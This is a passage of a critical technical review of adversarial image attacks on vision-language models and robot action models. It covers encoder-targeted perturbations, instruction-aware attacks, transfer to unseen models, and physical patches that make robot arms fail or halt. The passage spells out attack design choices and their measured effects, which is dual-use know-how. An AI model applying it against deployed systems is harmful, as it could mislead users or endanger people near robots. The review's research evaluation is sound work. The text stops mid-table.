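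The assumption that σ_min is above zero is plausible for LLaVA, because W maps 1,024 dimensions into 4,096 and so can preserve all of them. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the proof doesn't cover that model's nonlinear projector.

VEAttack minimises cosine similarity, which also puts a lower bound on the distance that the proposition concerns. If a token has length r and its cosine with the attacked version is c ≥ 0, the token has moved by at least r√(1 − c²), whatever its new length. At a cosine of 0.2, the token has moved by at least 0.98r, and with σ_min = 0.597 the projected token moves by at least 0.585r.

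A change of 0.585r could be small compared with the length of a projected token. If W stretches some directions by a factor of 20, a clean token could have a projected length of nearly 20r, and the guaranteed change would be only about 3% of that. The proposition sets no upper limit on the stretching, so it guarantees that the change is nonzero but not that it is noticeable.

### Patch tokens or the class token

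The second proposition is an argument for attacking patch tokens. Earlier encoder attacks minimised the cosine between the clean and attacked class tokens, or maximised the squared distance between them. Such attacks reach the patch tokens only indirectly, and Mei and colleagues estimate how much of the change gets through:

$$\frac{\|\Delta Z\|_F}{\|\Delta c\|_2}\;\le\;\frac{3+\epsilon}{\sqrt{N}}$$

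Here Δc is the change to the class token, ΔZ is the incidental change to the patch tokens, and ε is a small constant. For the encoder's 256 patches, 3/√256 is about 0.19, so the patch tokens would receive less than a fifth of the change aimed at the class token.

The proof traces the attack backwards and then forwards through one attention layer, assuming that the class token spreads its attention almost evenly over all 257 tokens. Each patch then contributes about 1/257 of what the class token takes in, so an attack on the class token only weakly affects any one patch. In the forward direction, each patch token changes by at most (2σ + σ²)/257 times the class token's change, where σ is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. Combining the changes in all 256 patch tokens multiplies this bound by √256, which gives about (2σ + σ²)/16.

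The 3 in the formula comes from setting σ to 1. Mei and colleagues measured a σ of 1.23 in the encoder's last layer, which raises the 3 to almost 4 and gives a limit of 0.25. That doesn't change the conclusion, but some of the other assumptions are harder to accept. The proof assumes that attention is spread evenly, but attention layers are useful largely because it isn't. The proof also covers only a single layer and assumes that the size of the change stays the same through all earlier layers. Finally, it treats the attack as one step along the gradient, whereas a real attack takes many steps.

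According to the proposition, the same ratio also holds after the projector, for the vectors that the language model receives. But the proof compares only the smallest changes that the projector guarantees in each case. The ratio of the actual changes could be larger by a factor of σ_max/σ_min, where σ_max is the most that the projector can stretch a vector. With a σ_min of 0.6 and a σ_max of 20, that factor would be 33. The limit would then rise from 0.25 to more than 8, and a limit above 1 doesn't show that attacking patch tokens is better.

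Mei and colleagues also measured the changes directly, and these measurements are better evidence than the proof. At every budget they tested, attacking the patch tokens changed both the encoder's and the projector's output much more than attacking the class token did.

### Does the change carry over to another model?

For attacks made on a surrogate model, Lu, Yu and colleagues give a bound that closely resembles Mei and colleagues' first proposition. They assume that a linear map A nearly converts the surrogate's features into the victim's:

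$$f_{\text{victim}}(v)=f_{\text{surrogate}}(v)\,A+e(v)$$

where e(v) is whatever the map fails to explain. They also assume that adding the adversarial patch never changes this residual by more than ε. If the surrogate's features move by Δz, the victim's features then move by Δg, with

$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

$$\|\Delta g\|_1\ge\frac{\sigma_{\min}(A)}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|\Delta z\|_1-\varepsilon$$

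where d is the number of entries in the features. The proof is again short. The victim's features move by Δz·A plus the change in the residual. The map stretches Δz by at least σ_min(A), and the residual can cancel at most ε of the result.

With σ_min(A) = 0.5, a surrogate movement of 10 and ε = 2, the victim must move by at least 3. With ε = 6, the bound is −1, which every movement satisfies. So the bound is informative only if the residual ε is small compared with σ_min(A) times the surrogate movement. The L1 version, which Lu, Yu and colleagues use to justify their L1 loss, is weaker. With 4,096 entries, √d is 64, so the guaranteed part is divided by 64.

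Their evidence for the assumption is that a linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features (R² = 0.654) and that the best-matched directions in the two feature spaces had correlations close to 1. These results suggest that the models have much in common, but they don't establish what the bound requires. More than a third of the variance is unexplained, so ε may not be small. The correlations describe the directions that carry over best, but σ_min(A) depends on the one that carries over worst. If even one direction fails to carry over, σ_min(A) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, even though an attack along the well-matched directions might transfer well.

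The residual must also stay small on attacked images. An optimiser with access only to the surrogate may well find changes specific to the surrogate, and a map fitted to other images is least reliable for those changes.

The assumption is most plausible when the victim is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the surrogate. A is then close to the identity matrix, σ_min(A) is close to 1, and the residual is small. Pang and colleagues rely on the same idea when they attack a robot model through its ancestor, but they give no bound. The bound gives little reason to expect transfer between models with different encoders and training data.

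## What happens to captions and answers

When an attack changes the image's vectors, the model could describe a different scene, guess, or still answer correctly, so researchers have had to measure the damage separately for each model.

### Attacking only the vision encoder

Mei and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report that VEAttack reduced captioning performance by 94.5% and question-answering performance by 75.7%, averaged over OpenFlamingo-9B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attacker had access only to the models' CLIP encoder. Clean scores come from the full datasets and attacked scores from 500 random images.

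| Test | Measure | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Drop at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions | CIDEr | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | Accuracy | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | Accuracy | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE (is this object present?) | F1 | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

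The 75.7% drop is for TextVQA alone, where the models answered only a third of the questions correctly before the attack. On VQAv2, a broader test, the drop is 45.2%. The captioning results are much more consistent, with scores falling by over 90% on both datasets. Most of that drop already occurs at a perturbation size of 2/255.

The POPE score of 49 that Mei and colleagues report fits random guessing as well as it fits hallucination. They interpret it as a sign that the attack makes models hallucinate because it is below 50. But half of POPE's questions are about objects that are in the picture, so a model answering at random would score 50, one that always answered "yes" would score 67, and one that always answered "no" would score 0.

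The same experiments compare VEAttack with other attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including VT-Attack, which *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced two years earlier. All results are at 4/255, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | COCO (CIDEr) | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 |
| Class token | Encoder | 25.5 | – | 50.0 |
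| Class token and patch tokens | Encoder | 10.5 | – | 42.0 |
| VEAttack (patch tokens) | Encoder | 7.1 | 10.1 | 38.4 |
| VT-Attack | Image and text encoders | 12.2 | 10.0 | 21.4 |
| Standard white-box | Whole model | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.3 |
| White-box ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 0.0 | – |

Patch tokens are a better target than the class token, and adding the class token to the loss weakens the attack. VEAttack damages captions more than the standard white-box attack does, even though it never uses a caption. The white-box attack damages answers more, and the ensemble does the most damage on both tasks where Mei and colleagues tested it.

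The white-box attacker has to know the task, though. A perturbation made to spoil answers on VQAv2 leaves the COCO caption score at 58.5, and one made to spoil captions leaves VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9. One exception is OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, where the caption attack lowered accuracy from 58.9 to 25.7, almost as far as VEAttack did (21.9).

VT-Attack lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQAv2 accuracy to 21.4, compared with 38.4 for VEAttack, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA shows the same gap. The attacks' different distance measures may be part of the reason. Mei and colleagues replaced VEAttack's cosine similarity with Kullback-Leibler divergence, one of the two measures VT-Attack uses. On the 7B model, this weakened the attack on captions, whose score rose from 7.1 to 34.3, but strengthened it on answers, with VQAv2 accuracy falling from 38.4 to 33.2.

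Mei and colleagues also tried adding the language model's hidden layers to the loss. CIDEr fell from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k but rose from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO, and the attack took nearly four times as long. Once the encoder's output is badly damaged, attacking the language model as well evidently adds little, at least if the aim is just a wrong caption.

VT-Attack is more elaborate than VEAttack. It pushes each patch token away from its clean value and from the centre of its original cluster, since patches of the same object tend to have similar tokens. It also pushes the class token away from the image's caption. Wang, Cao and colleagues tested the attack on eight LVLMs at 8/255, scoring each caption by its CLIP similarity to the clean photograph. LLaVA's score fell from 31.9 to 20.3. Removing the caption term raised that score only to 20.6, and made the attack very slightly more effective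 on OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP.

### Adding the instruction to the attack

The only text VT-Attack uses is a caption of the clean image. An attack might work better if it used the user's question or the answer the attacker wants.

#### InstructTA: guessing the instruction

*InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tries to make LVLMs give a chosen answer without knowing what the user will ask. Its surrogate model combines a vision encoder with the Q-Former from InstructBLIP. A Q-Former is a small transformer used as a projector, which compresses the image into 32 vectors. InstructBLIP's version also takes the instruction as input, so it can extract different features for different questions.

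InstructTA starts from the target answer. It uses GPT-4 to infer an instruction that might have led to that answer and to write nine paraphrases of it, and Stable Diffusion to generate an image of the answer. It then moves the photograph's Q-Former features towards those of the generated image, using randomly chosen versions of the instruction. A second loss term moves the encoder's image vector towards the target text, as in Zhao and colleagues' text matching.

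With a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, these are the percentages of responses that GPT-4 judged to describe the same things as the target:

| Victim | Text matching | Image matching | InstructTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 40.1 | 41.4 | 51.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.3 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| CogVLM | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Otter | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

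BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same vision encoder as the surrogate. For the other models, only the text-matching term used the victim's own encoder, and the attack succeeds much less often.

It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the instruction. On BLIP-2, the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time with a single guessed instruction and no text matching, worse than image matching with no instruction. Adding paraphrases raised this to 47.2%, and adding text matching raised it to 51.9%. Yet with text matching, using one instruction instead of ten lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points. Wang, Ma and colleagues never gave the Q-Former an irrelevant instruction, so the improvement over image matching could come from the Q-Former itself.

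When the test instructions were shuffled, so that a model received a different request from the one paired with the target answer, success rose to 56.1%. But all eleven requests ask for a description of the image in slightly different words (for example, "What does this picture represent?"), so this shows only that the attack still works when the request is reworded.

#### QAVA: unrelated questions

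Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, ran the test missing from InstructTA, though with an untargeted attack. QAVA pushes the Q-Former's output for a set of questions away from its clean value. They drew these questions at random from all 214,354 in the VQAv2 validation set, so most had nothing to do with the image. For comparison, they also used the questions the model would actually be asked.

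They attacked InstructBLIP with a budget of 8/255, using 32 images with 50 questions each. Accuracy on clean images was 78.0%.

| Questions used to make the attack | Accuracy after attacking the written answer | Accuracy after attacking the Q-Former's output |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 real questions | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| 1 random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| 10 random questions | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |

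An attack on the Q-Former doesn't need the right questions, unlike an attack on the written answer. One irrelevant question did nearly as much damage as all 50 real ones. Ten questions that another LVLM wrote specifically for each image did hardly any better, at 43.3%.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation. The simplest possibility is that the Q-Former extracts much the same information for any question, so an attack made with one question also disrupts answers to others. QAVA would then be a feature-deviation loss with a text input that barely matters. Their results on BLIP-2 fit this explanation. BLIP-2's standard Q-Former doesn't take the question as input, yet the attack still lowered the accuracy of one version from 62.1% to 32.3%. They don't report running QAVA on InstructBLIP with an empty question, which would help test the explanation.

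#### The projector-guided attack: using the target answer

In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) use text to specify the attack's goal. Their surrogate includes a Q-Former from early in training, before its developers had connected it to a language model. At that stage it can compare an image with a sentence, judge whether the two match, and write a caption. The attack uses all three abilities to pull the image towards the target text and away from a caption of the clean image.

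They call the attack black-box, but for open models they used the victim's own vision encoder, so the access is really grey-box. With a budget of 8/255, they measured the similarity between each model's caption and the target text:

| Victim | Unattacked image | Text matching | Image matching | Projector-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (7B) | 0.476 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA (13B) | 0.447 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
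| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | 0.430 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

The projector-guided attack clearly outperformed the other attacks on BLIP-2, which has a Q-Former, but only slightly outperformed them on the two LLaVA models, which don't. Removing the penalty for resembling the clean caption weakened the attack.

These figures conflict with InstructTA's. InstructTA also ran image matching with the victim's encoder, but this raised the similarity on LLaVA-1.5 only from 0.372 to 0.406. The two experiments used different versions of LLaVA and different targets (COCO captions in one, GPT-4V's answers in the other), but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

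Cao and colleagues then tried to make a model give a false answer to one question while still answering an unrelated question about the same image correctly. On LLaVA, the false answer appeared 66% of the time, and accuracy on the unrelated question was 75%. Some of these successes may be due to chance. In one of their examples, the question is whether a shoe is black or blue, and the false answer is "black". A model guessing without the image would answer "black" about half the time.

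### Newer and smaller models

Almost all of these victim models date from 2023 or early 2024. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, August 2026) reported encoder-only attacks on four newer open models. The smallest perturbation budget was 5% of the pixel range (about 13/255), roughly three times VEAttack's.

| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
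|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

An untargeted attack succeeded if a small language model judged that the descriptions of the clean and attacked images had different meanings. The success rates are high enough to call for a control measuring how often the judge finds different meanings in two descriptions of the same clean image, but Zini and colleagues' results don't include one. For targeted attacks, they paired 1,000 source images with random target images. Attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision almost always stopped it from describing the original scene but almost never made it describe the target image. Quadrupling the budget didn't improve targeted attacks on Phi, though it raised their success rate on Qwen to 25%.

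In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) steered newer models much more reliably with much smaller changes. Their attack, TokRA, uses a loss that contains no text and moves every visual token towards the token at the same position in a target photograph. It works on the projector's output, and on Qwen3-VL it covers all the visual input the language model receives, including the features that enter at its early layers.

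The evaluation used 469 pairs of COCO images. An attack counted as successful only if the model named the target as the main object, said that the target was present, and said that the original object was not.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL: all three | Qwen3-VL: confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL: all three | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
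| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

For comparison, they trained a white-box attack to make the model answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's name. Its success rate on the strict standard stayed at about 24% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255, mostly because the model kept confirming that the original object was there too. TokRA did better on every question except the one this attack had trained on. As with QAVA, attacking the visual vectors carries over to other questions better than training for a particular answer.

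Video was even easier to attack. At 1/255, where each colour value can change by at most one step, TokRA met the strict standard on 36% of 128 video pairs. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who had access to the model's visual pathway, knew which frames it would sample, and delivered them without recompression. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the responses, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. The attack failed to converge on LLaVA-1.5, so there are no results for a direct comparison with the older models.

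### Models the attacker doesn't have

As with Adversarial Illusions, transfer depends mostly on whether two models share an encoder. Mei and colleagues made perturbations on LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a large budget of 16/255 and gave the images to models with different encoders. MiniGPT-4's CIDEr score fell from 96.7 to 55.2, but mPLUG-Owl2 went only from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL from 138.5 to 131.2. Perturbations made on Qwen-VL's own encoder cut its score to 19.3 and left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 119.4, slightly above its clean score. (Attacks made on adversarially trained encoders travel much further.)

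QAVA shows the same pattern. Adversarial images made on InstructBLIP lowered the CIDEr score of MiniGPT-4, which uses the same encoder family, from 89.7 to 12.9. On LLaVA, which uses a different encoder family, the score fell from 116.9 to 82.3.

In 2025 figures from Cao and colleagues for commercial models, OpenAI's GPT gave the attacker's chosen false answer for 24% of 100 attacked images, and Google's Gemini did so for 15%. The best earlier method's success rates were 18% and 8%, but with only 100 images, a six-point difference could be chance. The researchers don't give the model versions in their table, though they name GPT-4o for their sample descriptions.

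Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025) claimed a far higher success rate in the title of their M-Attack paper, "over 90%" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Wang, Ma and colleagues retested M-Attack on open models with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it succeeded 1.7% of the time on BLIP-2 and 1.0% on LLaVA-1.5. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the attacked models and the tests differ, and M-Attack may need a larger budget. TokRA, the strongest of the 2026 attacks here, has no transfer results.

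### How the outputs go wrong

In the published examples, the attacked models usually write fluent sentences about something other than the image. Under VT-Attack, LLaVA described a dog lying on the ground as "a person holding a cellphone" and a dessert as "two people are standing together". VEAttack's outputs are similar. By contrast, Mei and colleagues noticed that the standard white-box attack tends to leave part of the original caption intact, such as "in the water" or "running".

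Hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but other caption scores support them. On COCO, VEAttack lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's SPICE score, which compares the objects and relationships in two captions, from 22.4 to 2.9. ROUGE-L, which rewards shared words in the same order, fell by a smaller proportion, from 56.6 to 30.7. This is consistent with captions keeping their usual form ("a something on a something") but losing their content.

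The replacement scene doesn't seem to be in the image either. Wang, Cao and colleagues gave one attacked image to several LVLMs and got descriptions completely unrelated to one another, although the same models agreed about the clean version. Apparently each language model generates its own scene. A reader couldn't tell from the description that anything was wrong, but the model's probabilities provide some evidence. Under VT-Attack, LLaVA's perplexity rose from 1.7 to 4.5, roughly equivalent to choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step instead of two. BLIP-2's perplexity rose less, from 2.4 to 3.0.

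Sometimes an attack weakens the original content in a model's answers without replacing it with anything definite. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar saw this when they adapted PA-Attack, an untargeted method, to aim at a target image. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of responses in which the model denied that the original object was present went from 7.5% to 31%, while the share naming the target stayed at around 0.5%. They describe the model's answers as becoming uncertain.

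A description can also combine both scenes. When TokRA altered a photograph of a dog with a cat as the target, Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph. At 4/255, the model confirmed the target but failed one of the other two questions in 42% of TokRA's attempts. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the image showed a mosaic bench with a red cushion, and the target was a dog lying on a bed. GPT-4o described the bench in detail and then added a small dog curled up on the cushion.

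#### When the question protects the answer

The wording of a question can help a model answer it even without usable visual information. QAVA reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy on open-ended questions from 67% to 22%, but on yes-or-no questions only from 94% to 74%. The 74% is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, so either some visual information survived the attack or the model could infer many of the answers from the wording. Running the model without an image would distinguish between these explanations, but neither QAVA's main results nor VEAttack's include that test.

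Wang, Cao and colleagues found a similar difference when they checked answers from Otter, another LVLM, by hand. Under VT-Attack, Otter's captions were wrong 91% of the time, its answers to requests for detail 83%, and its answers to general questions, such as whether the image contains a pen, 72%.

Mei and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to the image when answering a question. In LLaVA, the average attention from the output to the image tokens was 0.10 for captions and 0.08 for questions, while attention to the instruction rose from 0.35 to 0.47. The difference in attention to the image is small, and guessing alone could explain the accuracy gap.

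If the question helps, adding more context to the prompt might help further. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2024) tries this for image classification. Wang, Cao and colleagues describe their scheme as a way to improve robustness. It can only work to the extent that the context contains information the attacker hasn't altered.

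### From the encoder to the answer

Some answers stay correct even though the attack has changed the image's vectors. Mei and colleagues show an example in which LLaVA still correctly named a monitor's brand after VEAttack. To find out why the changed vectors didn't make such answers wrong, researchers have to examine the language model's internals.

Mei and colleagues plotted one visual token's vector at every layer of LLaVA's language model. For clean images the points form an orderly path from the first layer to the last, but for attacked images they scatter. This confirms that the attack's effect reaches the deeper layers, but a two-dimensional plot can't show whether it affects the answer.

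In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." when shown any of 200 COCO photographs. They attacked first the encoder alone and then the whole model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The loss in such an attack is low when the model assigns high probability to each word of the target, given the target words before it. This loss could fall almost to zero while the model still described the photograph correctly when generating text freely.

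Only 38 of the 200 images led the model to mention a coconut. For another nine, the attack on the encoder met the researchers' threshold but the output didn't change. For the remaining 153, the attack never met the threshold. The researchers then used the logit lens to find the rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 tokens. The table shows how the attack changed that rank. Negative numbers mean "coconut" became more likely.

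| Images | Number | Change at the projector's output | Change at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output mentions a coconut | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Encoder attack met the threshold, no coconut | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Encoder attack missed the threshold | 50 of the 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts every image to a similar degree and that the language model then determines the outcome by amplifying the corruption in some images and suppressing it in others. In the third group, the change becomes positive around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

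The table doesn't support this well. The first and third groups differ by definition in how well the attack on the encoder worked, so comparing them can't show that the encoder is irrelevant. The change at the projector's output is also 1.5 times as large in the first group as in the third, and in the first group it shrinks by the last layer instead of growing. The second group is the fairest test of suppression, because its encoder attack met the threshold but the output stayed the same. Its nine images show no suppression, since their final change is nearly as large as in the successful group. Even in the successful group, "coconut" ranks only about 15,000th at the last layer, so the lens probably misses whatever made the model write the word.

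Another result looks like a measurement error. Given the word "A", the model ranked the token for "coconut" 3,488th for all 200 photographs, attacked or clean. The researchers call this an architectural constant, but the rank should vary at least slightly between photographs if the model uses the image at all, so it seems more likely that the image never reached this calculation.

The results support a narrower claim, that a change in the visual vectors can fade before it reaches the answer. In the third group, the projector's output moved towards "coconut", but the trace was gone by the last layer. To show that particular layers remove it, a researcher could copy vectors from a clean run into an attacked one, layer by layer, and see when the output changes. Arokiaraj and colleagues wanted to do this but couldn't make it work with their setup.

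## What happens to robot actions

A change in an image's vectors can weaken before it reaches an LVLM's answer, and the same could happen before it reaches a robot's next movement. But a robot chooses many movements in a row, and an adversarial patch that stays in view can affect every one of them. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, an attempt can last up to 220 steps in LIBERO's Spatial suite and 520 in the Long suite.

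Their measurements on OpenVLA suggest that small errors add up. They compared the actions OpenVLA chose for clean and attacked versions of the same images, using a score on which 1 means identical actions. A square of random noise gave a score of 0.52, and their strongest attack gave 0.48. The difference is small, yet OpenVLA completed 66% of Spatial attempts with the noise in view and only 39% under attack. (The averages could also hide a few large errors at critical moments.)

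### EDPA with the victim's own encoder

Xu and colleagues tested EDPA against OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 on all four LIBERO suites, with an adversarial patch covering about 5% of the image. They ran 50 attempts per task with each of three random seeds, for a total of 6,000 attempts per model and condition. The attacker had access to the encoder and projector of the model under attack.

OpenVLA uses images from one fixed camera. The other two models also use a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view shifts as the arm moves. Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate in real time how one sticker would look from both cameras, so they pasted a separate adversarial patch into each camera's image. A real sticker would appear at a different angle in each image and would often be outside the wrist camera's view.

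Each cell in the table gives the failure rate in percent with no attack, with a square of random noise, and under EDPA.

| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 / 34.8 / 100.0 | 1.4 / 8.1 / 39.7 | 3.5 / 4.0 / 29.8 |
| Object | 12.0 / 39.2 / 100.0 | 2.0 / 15.9 / 52.3 | 2.3 / 4.3 / 39.5 |
| Goal | 26.9 / 37.9 / 100.0 | 2.8 / 5.1 / 80.8 | 12.0 / 17.5 / 44.3 |
| Long | 48.1 / 74.9 / 100.0 | 4.9 / 28.1 / 86.4 | 40.8 / 51.9 / 70.7 |
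| Mean | 25.3 / 46.7 / 100.0 | 2.8 / 14.3 / 64.8 | 14.7 / 19.4 / 46.1 |

OpenVLA failed every attempt under EDPA. Its mean failure rate rose by 75 percentage points, but noise alone raised it by 21. Noise did less harm to the other two models, so most of the damage to them came from the content of the adversarial patch. All three models failed more often as Xu and colleagues enlarged the patch from 2% to 10% of the image.

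OpenVLA-OFT's result stands out on the Goal suite, where noise hardly mattered but EDPA raised the failure rate to 81%. Only the instruction distinguishes one Goal task from another, so this is what one would expect if EDPA cut the link between words and image. π0 doesn't show the same pattern. The gap between its failure rates under EDPA and under noise was smaller on Goal (27 points) than on Object (35 points).

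#### Comparison with attacks on the action output

Earlier attacks on OpenVLA directly targeted its actions. The best known is UADA, which Taowen Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It optimizes an adversarial patch to push the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one, and it needs gradients through the whole model. Xu and colleagues measured a mean failure rate of 97.4% on OpenVLA, both for UADA and for a variant that targets only the direction of the arm's movement.

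EDPA's 100% is slightly higher, but all three attacks are near the maximum, so the difference is weak evidence that EDPA is stronger. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also tested a version of UADA on OpenVLA in *ExecGap*, and the robot never succeeded on the Spatial, Object or Goal suites. EDPA's advantage is that it doesn't need the language model's parameters.

Tang and colleagues also found that UADA reduced the gripper's average movement per step by about 70% on the Spatial suite and 87% on the Goal suite. The attacked arm evidently spends much of its time barely moving. Xu and colleagues describe EDPA as making the model repeat incorrect actions, but they didn't measure movement.

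### EDPA with less access

An attacker may not have images of the tasks the robot will perform. To test whether the attack works without them, Xu and colleagues made adversarial patches using only the Spatial suite and used them on the other three suites. OpenVLA still failed every time. OpenVLA-OFT failed 55% of the time, compared with 73% when the patch was made from the suite being tested, and π0 failed 48% of the time, compared with 52%.

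Xu and colleagues call the transferred attack comparable to the original one, which is truer of OpenVLA and π0 than of OpenVLA-OFT. The difference may have to do with fine-tuning, because π0 uses a single model for all four suites and OpenVLA-OFT has one for each. They also slightly overstate the rise for π0, at 33.7 points, because they compare attacked results from three suites with clean results from all four. When both sets of results come from the same three suites, the rise is 29.9 points.

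The attack weakened much more when the attacker had only the base model, the version that existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO. These are mean failure rates in percent over the four suites:

| Victim | Random noise | EDPA made on the base model | EDPA made on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 |

Xu and colleagues compare the transferred patches with clean images and say that the patches maintain "significant attack effectiveness". Compared with noise, though, the patch made on π0's base model added fewer than five points.

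### UPA-RFAS: from OpenVLA to models the attacker lacks

Lu, Yu and colleagues made their UPA-RFAS patches using OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT and π0. For OpenVLA-OFT, they tested one model trained on all four LIBERO suites together and four models that each specialised in one suite. They ran 100 attempts per suite.

The results are labeled "simulated" and "physical" according to how the patch was made, but both sets come from the LIBERO simulator. The simulated patch was made using simulated images and a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the Long suite. The physical patch was made using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. The table gives task success rates in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. For the older attacks, UADA and related attacks, it shows whichever did best.

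| Victim | No attack | Older attack, simulated | UPA-RFAS, simulated | Older attack, "physical" | UPA-RFAS, "physical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint model | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65.0 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate models | 97.0 | 60.75 | 43.5 | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 83.5 |

The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% is the most striking transfer result for any of these attacks, but it comes from the case most favourable to the attacker, where the victim model is derived from OpenVLA and the patch was made with images from the same simulator.

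Against the separate models, UPA-RFAS's lead over older attacks comes mainly from the Object suite, where it reduced task success to 43% and no older attack reduced it below 86%. On the Long suite, which supplied the images for the patch, several older attacks did just as well, reducing success to 3% or 4%. On the Goal suite, two older attacks did slightly better than UPA-RFAS.

The older attacks' results also show that UADA can transfer to another model, which Xu and colleagues didn't test because they thought it would be difficult. UADA cut the joint model's success rate to 41.25%. An attacker needs OpenVLA's action tokens to make a UADA patch, but can then show the patch to another robot without them.

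Lu and colleagues include no noise control for these transfer tests. This matters little for a fall to 5.75%, but it makes the smaller effects hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues' noise squares left OpenVLA-OFT at about 86% success, close to the rates under the older attacks on the separate models in the "physical" setting. The π0 results are even harder to interpret, because UPA-RFAS beat the best older attack in the simulated setting by 2.5 points, or ten attempts out of 400.

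Larger patches reduced success much more. Against the separate models in the "physical" setting, success fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. Some of that drop must come from covering more of the scene, but without results for noise squares of each size, it's impossible to say how much.

#### Real robots

Lu and colleagues suggest that the "physical" attack is weaker partly because a real robot smooths its movements and can absorb some errors. That can't explain the gap in the table, since those tests used no real robot. The two settings differ in their source models and images, and either difference could be the cause.

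In a small trial on a real robot, with three tasks repeated three times and the patch in different positions, every attacked attempt failed. The paper reports no trials with a noise patch, so the robot might have failed partly because there was an unfamiliar object on the table.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a targeted attack and gives a more convincing demonstration on a real robot arm. When the experimenters put the printed patch in view, the arm moved to the position they had chosen and stopped. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

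### Attacks made on the public ancestor

Pang and colleagues asked whether someone could attack a robot model using only the public LVLM it was built from. The robot models OpenVLA and UniVLA were built from Prismatic-7B, and π0.5, the successor to π0, was built from PaliGemma-3B.

Each suite had 500 attempts, averaged over five adversarial patches, with the patch in a new random position for every attempt. As in the other studies, the patch covered 5% of the image. The controls were noise and a plain grey square. EDPA and UPA-RFAS were adapted by computing their losses on the ancestor, which meant dropping the parts of UPA-RFAS that use attention and the instruction. The study's own joint attack combines its loss on the projector's output with the loss that suppresses evidence for words in the instruction. The table gives mean success rates in percent for patches made with LIBERO images.

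| In the robot's view | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.8 | 93.1 | 96.6 |
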